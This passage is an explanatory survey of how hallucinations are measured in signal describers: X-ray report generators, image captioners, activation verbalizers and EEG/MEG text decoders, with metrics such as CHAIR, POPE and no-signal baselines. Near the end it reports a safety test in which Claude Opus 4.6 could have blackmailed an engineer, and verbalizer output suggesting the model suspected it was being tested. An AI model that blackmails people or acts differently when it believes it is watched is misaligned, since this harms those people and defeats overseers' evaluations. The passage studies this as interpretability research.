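The comparisons are correct in the hospital, so another option is to keep them and give the generator the information the radiologist had. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of MedGemma-4B. One received a single image. The other also received, when available, further views, the reason for the examination, the technique and up to two earlier studies.

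They then tested both versions without any of this context and counted reports containing one of 33 expressions such as "unchanged" or "new". In the findings section, which lists what the images show, the share was 22.9 per cent for the first version and 10.7 per cent for the second. In the impression, the radiologist's short conclusion, it was 43.8 and 25.8 per cent. The second version had trained on patients with and without earlier studies, so it could learn to make comparisons only when there was an earlier study, but it still made many without one. This is probably because some radiologists who wrote the training reports had compared the image with older studies, or with scans from elsewhere, that the model never received. The count may also include uses of words like "recent" that make no comparison.

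Training with context did little to improve the reports themselves unless the model also had context during testing. On the main test set, a score for clinical accuracy of the findings rose from 40.2 to 43.4 with context in both training and testing, but only to 40.6 when the testers withheld it. For the impression, the corresponding scores were 52.7, 57.1 and 51.6. A hospital would therefore have to connect the generator to its archive to get the full benefit. Newer systems assume such a connection but can also work when earlier records are missing. *TALON* (2026), for example, uses a single model for first visits and for patients with one or several earlier X-rays, and also gives the model the time since each one.

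### Questions that an activation may not answer

Activation verbalizers can have the same fault in their training data, but it is harder to find because nobody can see what an activation contains by looking at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from LatentQA, the question set that also helped train the first activation oracles. A user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, the assistant agrees, and the user then invites it to share a thought-provoking idea. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the training answer is that it presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The activations may well encode the paradox and the quantum mechanics, but the quoted phrase would suit almost any interesting conversation, and the assistant has not yet presented a paradox.

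Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that many LatentQA answers are hard to recover from the activations. An oracle that has to answer anyway learns to guess, or to give vague answers that are seldom wrong. They also object that the questions concern details of a user's prompt rather than the target model's own reasoning. They base these objections on reading the data and do not report what share of the questions is unanswerable.

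Their replacement starts from reasoning that the target model wrote out while working on a problem. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. Sonnet is told to choose a question that is hard to answer from the words of the first part but could plausibly be answered from the activations at that point, such as where the reasoning is heading. The first condition is meant to prevent *text inversion*, in which an oracle recovers the text from the activations and answers from the text alone. The second is meant to make the question answerable, but Sonnet judges this without access to the activations. It can still ask about a step that the target model had not yet worked out at the split, in which case the activations don't contain the answer.

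To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for oracles, and adjusted the scores so that guessing earns 0. They retrained the oracle with one change to the original recipe at a time, using three random starts. The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the score to 0.310. Separately, replacing ordinary web text with the target model's own writing in the task of predicting nearby tokens raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from several layers and a stronger insertion of the activations raised the score to 0.435.

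The new questions gave the largest single improvement, about a third of the total. However, they differ from LatentQA's in several ways: a newer model wrote them, they concern the target model's own reasoning, and they are supposed to be answerable. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from answerability.

Measured hallucination at first got worse with the new questions. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to more specific answers, since a vague answer gives a grader little to mark as false. Suppose an oracle gives ten answers, of which eight are too vague to be wrong and one of the other two is false. Its measured hallucination rate is 10 per cent. After better training, all ten answers are specific and three are false. The measured rate is now 30 per cent, although the share of specific answers that are false has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. A hallucination rate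 is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of specificity. Apart from the initial drop, Bauer and colleagues' score for avoiding hallucination improved with each change, from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. Their score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205 over the whole recipe.

Supplying missing input helps here too, because the answer to a question may be spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations the oracle received. When they asked the original oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning, its answers scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received those of the last 50 tokens.

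### Summaries of what a model might be thinking

The feature lists, or summaries, that Claude Opus 4.5 writes for an NLA's warm start go beyond the signal, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness". One of their snippets, about a political purge in Korea, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". The resulting summary includes the need to complete the dynasty's name, which the activation at that point very probably encodes. It also includes section headings quoted from earlier in the text and a prediction that the account of a cabinet meeting will contain dialogue. The activation may not encode those headings, and the target model may not have made that prediction.

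The prompt also invites Opus to quote examples from the snippet. Opus can copy them from the text, but the verbalizer must produce quotations from a single vector, which may preserve the topic but not the wording. This probably contributes to invented quotations such as the white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the bias by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations, where Opus might speculate about the assistant's character, but they did not study the effect closely.

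In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) altered the summaries before training NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The NLAs resisted some changes, such as added irrelevant statements. But when the summaries consisted entirely of implausible statements, the trained NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3 per cent of its own statements were implausible. A reconstructor can learn which false statement goes with which activation, so the reward does little to favour replacing it with a true one.

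The penalty that keeps the text readable also makes correction harder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those it had just after the warm start. It therefore penalizes any move away from the style of the summaries, including a move towards fewer guesses. Better summaries would not solve the whole problem, because when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims grew during the reinforcement learning that follows the warm start.

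### Inspecting the training pairs

An inspection begins with a random sample of pairs. If a kind of unsupported statement occurs in 3 per cent of the texts, a sample of 100 will include at least one example about 95 per cent of the time. The reader should receive exactly what the describer will receive, such as one X-ray at the reduced resolution without the patient's file. The reader then marks each sentence as derivable from that input, partly derivable or not derivable. A good guess counts as not derivable.

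For activations, a comparison between two training runs can replace the reader. One verbalizer trains on the true pairs of activations and texts, and another trains on the same texts shuffled among the activations. If the first predicts a held-out sentence no better than the second, it has found nothing in the activation that helps predict that sentence. This does not prove that the information is absent, since a better verbalizer might find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar comparison, over whole texts, to decide how strongly to insert activations into the verbalizer.

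There are three ways to treat a sentence that fails. The table applies them to "The left effusion has grown since Tuesday."

| Choice | Resulting training pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sentence | The report no longer mentions the effusion. | The generator loses an example of a finding and may learn to leave such findings out. |
| Rewrite it | The report says "There is a left effusion." | Editing takes money or expert time and misses some cases. A sentence that gives only the change needs someone to look at the image again. |
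| Supply the missing input | Tuesday's X-ray joins the new one, and the sentence stays. | Developers need the earlier X-rays for training, and users need them later. The generator must also train on patients who have none. |

Dropping a sentence makes sense when it contains nothing useful besides the comparison, as with "No change from prior image". Rewriting suits a sentence that combines a finding with a comparison. Supplying the missing input, such as the prior image, is worth the extra effort when users want to know what changed. After any of these repairs, someone should read a fresh sample of the training texts and the describer's output, because a count based on the filter's keywords will miss whatever the filter missed.

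## Checking each claim against what is known about the signal

The most direct test of a trained describer is to split its descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the truth about the signal. That truth must come from another source, such as the objects people labelled in a photograph, a radiologist's report on an X-ray, the story played to a person in the scanner, or the text given to the target model.

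This comparison reveals hallucinations but not prior-driven claims that happen to be true. Suppose a report generator did not use its X-rays and listed the same ten findings as absent every time. If each finding were absent in 95 per cent of patients, 95 per cent of the generator's claims would pass on average.

### Objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues designed the usual score for captions, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program lists the objects that each caption mentions and looks up whether they are in the photograph. This gives one fraction per object and one per caption (or "sentence"):

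CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Here is an invented set of four captions.

| Caption | Objects counted | Absent from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A man and a dog on a bench | person, dog, bench | bench |
| A laptop, a keyboard and a mouse | laptop, keyboard, mouse | keyboard, mouse |
| A cat asleep on a couch | cat, couch | none |
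| A red bus beside a lamp post | bus | none |

The captions mention nine objects, three of which are absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 3/9, or 33 per cent. Two of the four captions contain an error, so CHAIRₛ is 50 per cent.

CHAIR counts the bus caption as correct even if the bus is green and there is no lamp post. It covers only the 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, and lamp posts are not among them. It also does not check colours, positions or actions.

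The program turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions for that photograph include it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because using only one produced false alarms. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see.

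CHAIR still raises some false alarms. In an example from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon, and CHAIR counts the people as a hallucination. It can also mistake the colour orange for the fruit. It misses some real hallucinations too, such as a second person in the caption when the photograph shows only one person, because it checks which kinds of object are present and not how many.

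CHAIR does not penalise omissions. If the four captions above were cut to "a man", "a laptop", "a cat" and "a bus", both scores would fall to zero. Longer captions have more chances to name an absent object. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model mPLUG-Owl for a "short caption", and 25.4 per cent of its captions named an absent object. When they asked for a "brief description", the captions were nearly three times as long and the share rose to 76.8 per cent. A fair comparison of two captioners therefore needs captions of similar length, or a second score for how many of the objects present each one mentions.

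Even so, CHAIR catches errors that older scores miss. CIDEr, an older score, measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human captions, with more weight on unusual phrases. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, a captioner wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, although there was no bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while another captioner's caption that left out the bench scored 0.54.

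Training a captioner to raise its CIDEr score can therefore make it less accurate. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared several captioners with and without such training. On photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object, the training raised VinVL Base's CIDEr score from 83.1 to 87.5, but it also raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the photograph from 21.2 to 32.1 per cent. For OFA Large on familiar kinds of photograph, however, that share fell from 8.9 to 8.1 per cent.

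### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of caption length by asking about objects directly. In their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a model answers six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the objects are present and three are absent. The test has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

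- **random:** any absent objects
- **popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection
- **adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in this photograph, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen

Comparing the versions gives some evidence about the language prior, since the photographs stay the same and only the plausibility of the absent objects changes. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested in 2023, answered 88.7 per cent of questions correctly on the random version and 74.4 per cent on the adversarial one. It did about equally well on present objects in both, so its accuracy on absent objects must have dropped from about 84 to 55 per cent.

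Three of the other models answered "yes" to nearly everything. This is easy to miss in the main POPE score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it gets an F1 of 0.67 without using the photograph.

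The score also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested LLaVA-1.5, whose vocabulary has several tokens for "yes" and "no". When they compared the probabilities of two particular tokens, neither of which the model ever produced as an answer, the F1 on the adversarial version was 76.1 per cent, against 82.2 per cent for the answers the model gave. This difference is larger than the improvement reported on this test for five of six published methods for reducing hallucination. They could not establish which scoring method those papers had used.

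By 2026, the original POPE was too easy to distinguish well between good models, and many of the remaining errors were in its labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the objects labelled as present, 9.3 per cent were absent and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. The original annotators had, for example, mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli. With corrected labels, many models were right more than 90 per cent of the time on both present and absent objects, and the model that had ranked first out of 17 fell to tenth.

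*SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the picture and checks the others further. On POPE, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong according to the original labels. With corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. This put the accuracy of the single-view answers at 98.0 per cent, but the system had selected these questions as safe to answer quickly.

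Models still make many errors on harder questions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 14 per cent for GPT-5 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on questions about whether an object exists. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a rate of 9.5 per cent, so a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable on these questions. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 78.4 per cent correct on such questions when they spanned several images.

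*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about absent objects that resemble something in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. Ten models scored an average of 97.4 per cent on objects that were present and 77.8 per cent on the absent lookalikes. The average fell to 43.5 per cent when the question assumed the lookalike was there, for instance by asking where the magazine was.

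A model can score well on POPE and still write many faulty descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-NeXT answered 80 to 90 per cent of POPE questions correctly, but 40.7 per cent of its captions named an absent object. Only 12.1 per cent of the objects it named were absent. If a caption mentions four objects and each has an independent 12.1 per cent chance of being absent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.879⁴, or about 40 per cent. The error rate per description therefore also matters to anyone who reads whole descriptions.

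### Findings in radiology reports

A generated X-ray report is usually compared with the report a radiologist wrote about the same image. The simplest scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare the wording. The invented reports below show how such a score can be higher for the worse report. The overlap is twice the number of words shared by the generated report and the radiologist's report, divided by the total number of words in both.

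| Report | Text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The heart is normal in size. There is no pleural effusion. There is a small left pneumothorax. | |
| Generator A | The heart is normal in size. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. | 0.88 |
| Generator B | Small pneumothorax on the left. Normal heart. No effusion. | 0.62 |

Generator A missed the collapsed lung but used the stock phrases that fill most reports, and it beats Generator B, which got everything right.

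A better way to score reports is to extract the findings from both and compare them. CheXbert, for example, is a small language model that labels a report for each of a fixed list of conditions. If the score counts only conditions reported as present, Generator A gets 0 for the reports above and Generator B gets 1. But the labels miss any condition not on the list, and a label such as "pneumothorax" doesn't record whether the collapse is small or large, left or right. RadGraph, another extractor, also records links between findings and body parts. Either program may misread a report.

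Newer scores use a large language model as a judge. It receives the two reports and lists the errors in the generated one. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, compared five such methods with the marks of experts. In one of their two test sets, the experts had counted errors of six clinical kinds:

- a finding that is not in the reference
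- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that is not in the reference
- a missing change since an earlier examination

The last item is unfair to a generator that receives only one X-ray. The generator could also often avoid the penalty by always writing "unchanged". Before using these judges, an evaluator should therefore remove comparisons from the reference reports or give the generator the earlier image.

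Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of report pairs that the judge and the expert rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. A τ of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In the second test set, where experts gave each report an overall mark from 0 to 5, the best of ten language models, given no examples or extra training, reached 0.463. Leaving ties aside, it agreed with the expert on about 73 per cent of pairs. That level of agreement is useful for comparing two generators over hundreds of reports but is weak evidence about any single report.

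The result also depends on what the experts were asked to mark. Adding up the errors found by GPT-4.1 mini gave a τ of 0.561 where the experts had counted errors, but only 0.197 where they had given an overall mark. The benefit of extra training can also be limited to one test set. A judge trained on marks from the second test set reached 0.578 on other reports from that set but 0.185 on the first.

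Another way to validate a judge is to insert errors into correct reports and see whether it finds them. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add one to three false findings to a report or remove one to three real ones. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible. The judges caught most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever there was more than one. This weakness matters because a generator that relies too much on its prior will tend to leave out rare findings.

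General-purpose models still make many errors on X-rays. *HalluCXR* (2026) used a keyword program that handles negation, and it detected hallucinations in 71.1 per cent of GPT-5.1's outputs and 71.2 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's. A language-model judge also rated how serious the errors were, and its ratings were within one level of human ratings in 97.1 per cent of a sample. This is a lenient standard, since ratings one level apart can disagree about whether an error belongs in the most serious category.

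The choice of judge alone can change a hallucination rate by several points. In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, a 2026 paper on questions about satellite and aerial images, three judges rated the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Its hallucination rate was 56.9 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 58.0 per cent with Qwen3-Max and 64.2 per cent with GPT-5.2, which was stricter about faulty reasoning. Rates from different judges are not comparable, so a small improvement should appear under more than one judge.

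### Stories decoded from brain recordings

In brain decoding, one could check the decoded text claim by claim against the story the volunteer heard. Most studies instead calculate how similar the two texts are, which is quicker but doesn't separate content from style.

Suppose the volunteer hears "I got out of the car and she was standing by the door". One decoder produces "and then I said to her that I was going to the house", which could come from almost any personal story. Four of its 13 words match: "and", "I", "was" and "the". Another produces "stepping from my vehicle I saw a woman waiting at the entrance", which has the right meaning, but only two of its 12 words match. METEOR would count "vehicle" as a synonym for "car", but it would still credit the generic sentence for common words.

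Researchers also compare the meanings of passages using *embeddings*, vectors that a language model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They usually compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. But two passages from the same kind of story already have a lot in common, such as a first-person speaker, the past tense and everyday subjects.

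To see the effect, suppose every passage's vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part c that all the stories share and a part d that is particular to the passage. Let c account for 80 per cent of the squared length, and let the particular parts of different passages be at right angles to c and to each other. Then:

similarity of two unrelated passages = 0.8

similarity of a passage to text containing only the shared part = 0.8 / √0.8 ≈ 0.89

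Generic text with no specific details is closer to the heard passage than a real passage from another story would be. A decoder that outputs specific details scores 0.8 + 0.2r, where r is the similarity between its details and the true ones. It scores higher than the generic text only when r is above 0.47. A decoder that outputs vague text about people talking at home can therefore score higher than one that gets a third of the details right.

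The numbers are invented, but the problem affects any similarity score that gives credit to ordinary text from the same genre. Such a score means little unless it is compared with the score a decoder would get without the recording.

### Claims about activations

For an activation verbalizer, the usual reference is the text that the target model had read up to the token where the researchers took the activation. A judge, itself a language model, receives this source text and the description. In the procedure of Lek and colleagues, the judge splits the description into small separate claims and gives each one of three labels:

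- **supported**, if the source states or implies it
- **contradicted**, if it conflicts with the source
- **unsupported**, if the source gives no evidence either way

For the first two labels, the judge must quote the passage it relies on, which makes it harder to approve a claim just because it sounds plausible.

In one example, the source gives a singer's stage name and says that "his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly says that the text is giving a man's real name, but the three names it offers, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. The last two have endings similar to "Grizzell", so a little of the spelling may have come from the activation while the verbalizer made up the rest.

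Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They also had another judge answer classification questions from the descriptions alone. The questions covered 12 tasks, such as identifying the topic, sentiment, tense or language, and checking whether a certain name occurred.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text taken up by such claims | Classification questions answered correctly |
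|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

At least three quarters of the claims had no support, yet a reader could answer about four in five questions correctly from the same descriptions. The two results measure different things. Suppose a description correctly says that a text is a biography of a musician, then adds four invented names and quotations. Only one of its five claims is supported, but that one is enough to identify the topic. A false detail can also be informative, since a wrong surname still shows that the text was giving someone's name. Guessing alone would get some of the questions right, though, because each offered between two and 14 answers.

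To see which claims fail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims, check them and sort them by specificity. For a text about Korean historical records, one claim about the theme was that the text concerned records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim was that it mentioned a historical figure named Jungjong, and the most specific claims included supposed quotations. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text, like the title "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" mentioned earlier. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single label.

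The less likely a true claim was beforehand, the better evidence it is that the verbalizer read the activation. A verbalizer that had no activation could write "This is an English text that explains something" and often be right, because that is true of a large part of the web. It would almost never write "Records of the Joseon dynasty", which is true of very few texts. Counting supported claims gives both statements the same credit.

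An unsupported claim may correctly describe what the target model predicts will come next, such as the planned "rabbit" in the couplet. Lek and colleagues' judge excludes explicit predictions about future text, but it may miss a prediction that the verbalizer has written as a quotation.

The judge also leaves out claims about the target model's hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise limit their results to claims about the input text. So these rates cover the claims for which people least need a verbalizer, since anyone with the source text can read it. Verbalizers are attractive because they make claims about what the model is thinking, but there is no reference text to check those claims against. For example, in one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA's description included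 the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

It is unclear how well the error rate for checkable claims applies to a claim that Claude suspected it was being tested. The same verbalizer wrote both kinds of claim, and its training never rewarded it for being truthful about either. But a suspicion of being tested is more like a theme than a quotation, and themes hold up better when checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the program that counted these suspicions by having two of them read 186 descriptions, and they agreed with it on 97 per cent. This confirms that the descriptions mention a suspicion, but not that Claude had one. The evidence for that is indirect. For example, when they rewrote the test scenarios to be more realistic, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a suspicion less often.

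## Taking the signal away

Checking claims against the truth does not separate what a describer read from what it would have written anyway. An evaluator can find out by running the describer with its signal missing, blanked or replaced by noise, and scoring the output in the usual way. This score is the *no-signal baseline*. The signal earns credit only for what it adds:

contribution of the signal = score with the signal − score without it

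Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on one set of questions about pictures, and 85 per cent on the same questions without the pictures. On another set it scores 60 per cent with the pictures and 20 per cent without them. The first score is higher, but the pictures added only 5 points to it, compared with 40 to the second.

### Pictures that nobody attached

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University tested what models do when a question refers to a picture that isn't there. They wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, from bird photographs to brain scans, and sent them to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with no picture attached. On average, the models described the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time without mentioning that it was missing or expressing any doubt. Asadi and colleagues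 call such a description a *mirage*. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

These descriptions can be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer.

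The models do not always invent normal findings. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result. A report generator trained on hospital archives would lean towards normal findings, but a general model learns from a different collection. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that pictures get into such collections because they show something noteworthy.

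Asadi and colleagues tested four of the models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their scores on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

This share overstates what a model can work out from the wording, because random guessing also earns marks. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70 per cent with pictures would score about 50 per cent by guessing, which is 71 per cent of its original score. The table corrects for chance, using the paper's figures for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects), all of which are multiple-choice benchmarks.

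| Benchmark | Correct with images | Correct without | Chance | Share of score kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 still kept about half its score without the images. Gemini 3 Pro depended more on the images, keeping only 47 to 55 per cent of its score on these three benchmarks even before any correction for chance.

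Some questions give away their answers in ways that are hard to notice. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every large vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Because the training and test questions came from the same source, the result mainly shows that the questions contain enough regularities for a model to answer them without an X-ray. It doesn't show that the larger models answer them that way.

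The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. In another run, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if a picture were present. The extra instruction may also have made it more cautious. Either way, announcing the removal lowers the baseline and makes the pictures look more useful than they are, so an evaluator should keep the original prompt.

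### Retests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these, but some behave in much the same way. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions paired equally often with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. When the right image was missing, Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 76 per cent of the time, Kimi K3 92 per cent and GPT-5.4 97 per cent. The paper reports these rates as 57.3, 68.9 and 72.6 per cent of all cases, three-quarters of which lacked the right image.

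Those figures combine black images with wrong ones, and they are probably too high. The judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only whether the answer expressed uncertainty, so a model that correctly described the wrong image could still count as failing. When Ahmed and colleagues compared a similar judge with human labellers, the judge labelled 49 per cent of cases as mirages and the humans labelled 25 per cent. The figures also depend on the prompt. When Miah and colleagues asked the models to decide first whether the image fitted the question, the rate fell to 11.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 17.7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

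Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports a lower rate for another medical test. When the supporting images were left out, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18 per cent of cases, relying on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

The baseline also varies with the kind of question. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with the images removed. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12 per cent without the image and 89 per cent with it. On MedXpertQA-MM, it was 41 per cent without the image and 43 per cent with it, so the images barely improved accuracy. These results are weak evidence about GPT-5.5, because 79 per cent of its responses without an image were empty.

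### Inside the network

A model that gives the same answer with and without a picture may have ignored the picture, or the picture may happen to support the answer the model would have guessed. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, for signs that distinguish these cases.

They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. They then reworded the questions slightly and collected cases in which one wording led to a mirage-like response and another, about the same image, did not. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of response using the model's activations while the image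 was present.

On sets where guessing would be right half the time, these classifiers were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that used only the words of the response was right 45 to 67 per cent of the time. The activations therefore seem to carry some information that the wording doesn't, although in one case the advantage was only one point. Classifiers that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 71 to 97 per cent. This is partly expected, because the labels came from comparing those two runs.

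Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the wording alone or forms internal states like those a real picture would cause and answers from them. Their main evidence is that the classifiers usually did better on a benchmark of short questions about radiology images, where the wording gave little help, than on two benchmarks with more informative questions. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that read the image properly would count as mirage-like whenever the image confirmed its guess.

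### Noise in place of a brain recording

Brain decoding has had a version of this problem, and a common way of scoring made it worse. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups reported that they could turn EEG from people reading sentences into text. In many of their tests, the decoder received the correct previous word at every step, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. This is normal in training, but during testing it gives the decoder information that no real user could supply. For example, a language model given "the United States House of" can predict "Representatives" without any brain recording.

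*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained three language models, each with an encoder for the brain data, on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each trained version on both. The table gives the BLEU-1 scores for one of the models, BART. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that occur in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With correct previous words | With its own previous words |
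|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, but the EEG added nothing to the score with or without it. For a sentence from a film review, the decoder trained on EEG and the one trained on noise produced identical garbled text under teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, the EEG decoder wrote that someone was elected to the House of Representatives in 1946, and the noise decoder wrote that someone was educated at the University of Virginia. Both statements are typical of the Wikipedia biographies in the training data.

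One of the other models, T5, scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise after training on EEG. But on one of the two datasets, a T5 trained and tested on noise closed about half of that gap, and Jo and colleagues give no margins of error, so the difference may be chance. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several representative systems still depend on teacher forcing in evaluation because they produce nothing useful without it. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) recommends testing with and without teacher forcing and adding noise baselines.

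Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, has given better results. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) decoded MEG recordings of a person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. Their system first guesses each word from a list of 250. A language model then chooses among possible sequences and fills in words that are not on the list. For the baseline, they fed the trained system noise with the same mean and spread as real recordings. The scores are BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1.

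| Method | Real recording | Noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word at each position | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Language model chooses the sequence | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Language model also fills in missing words | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

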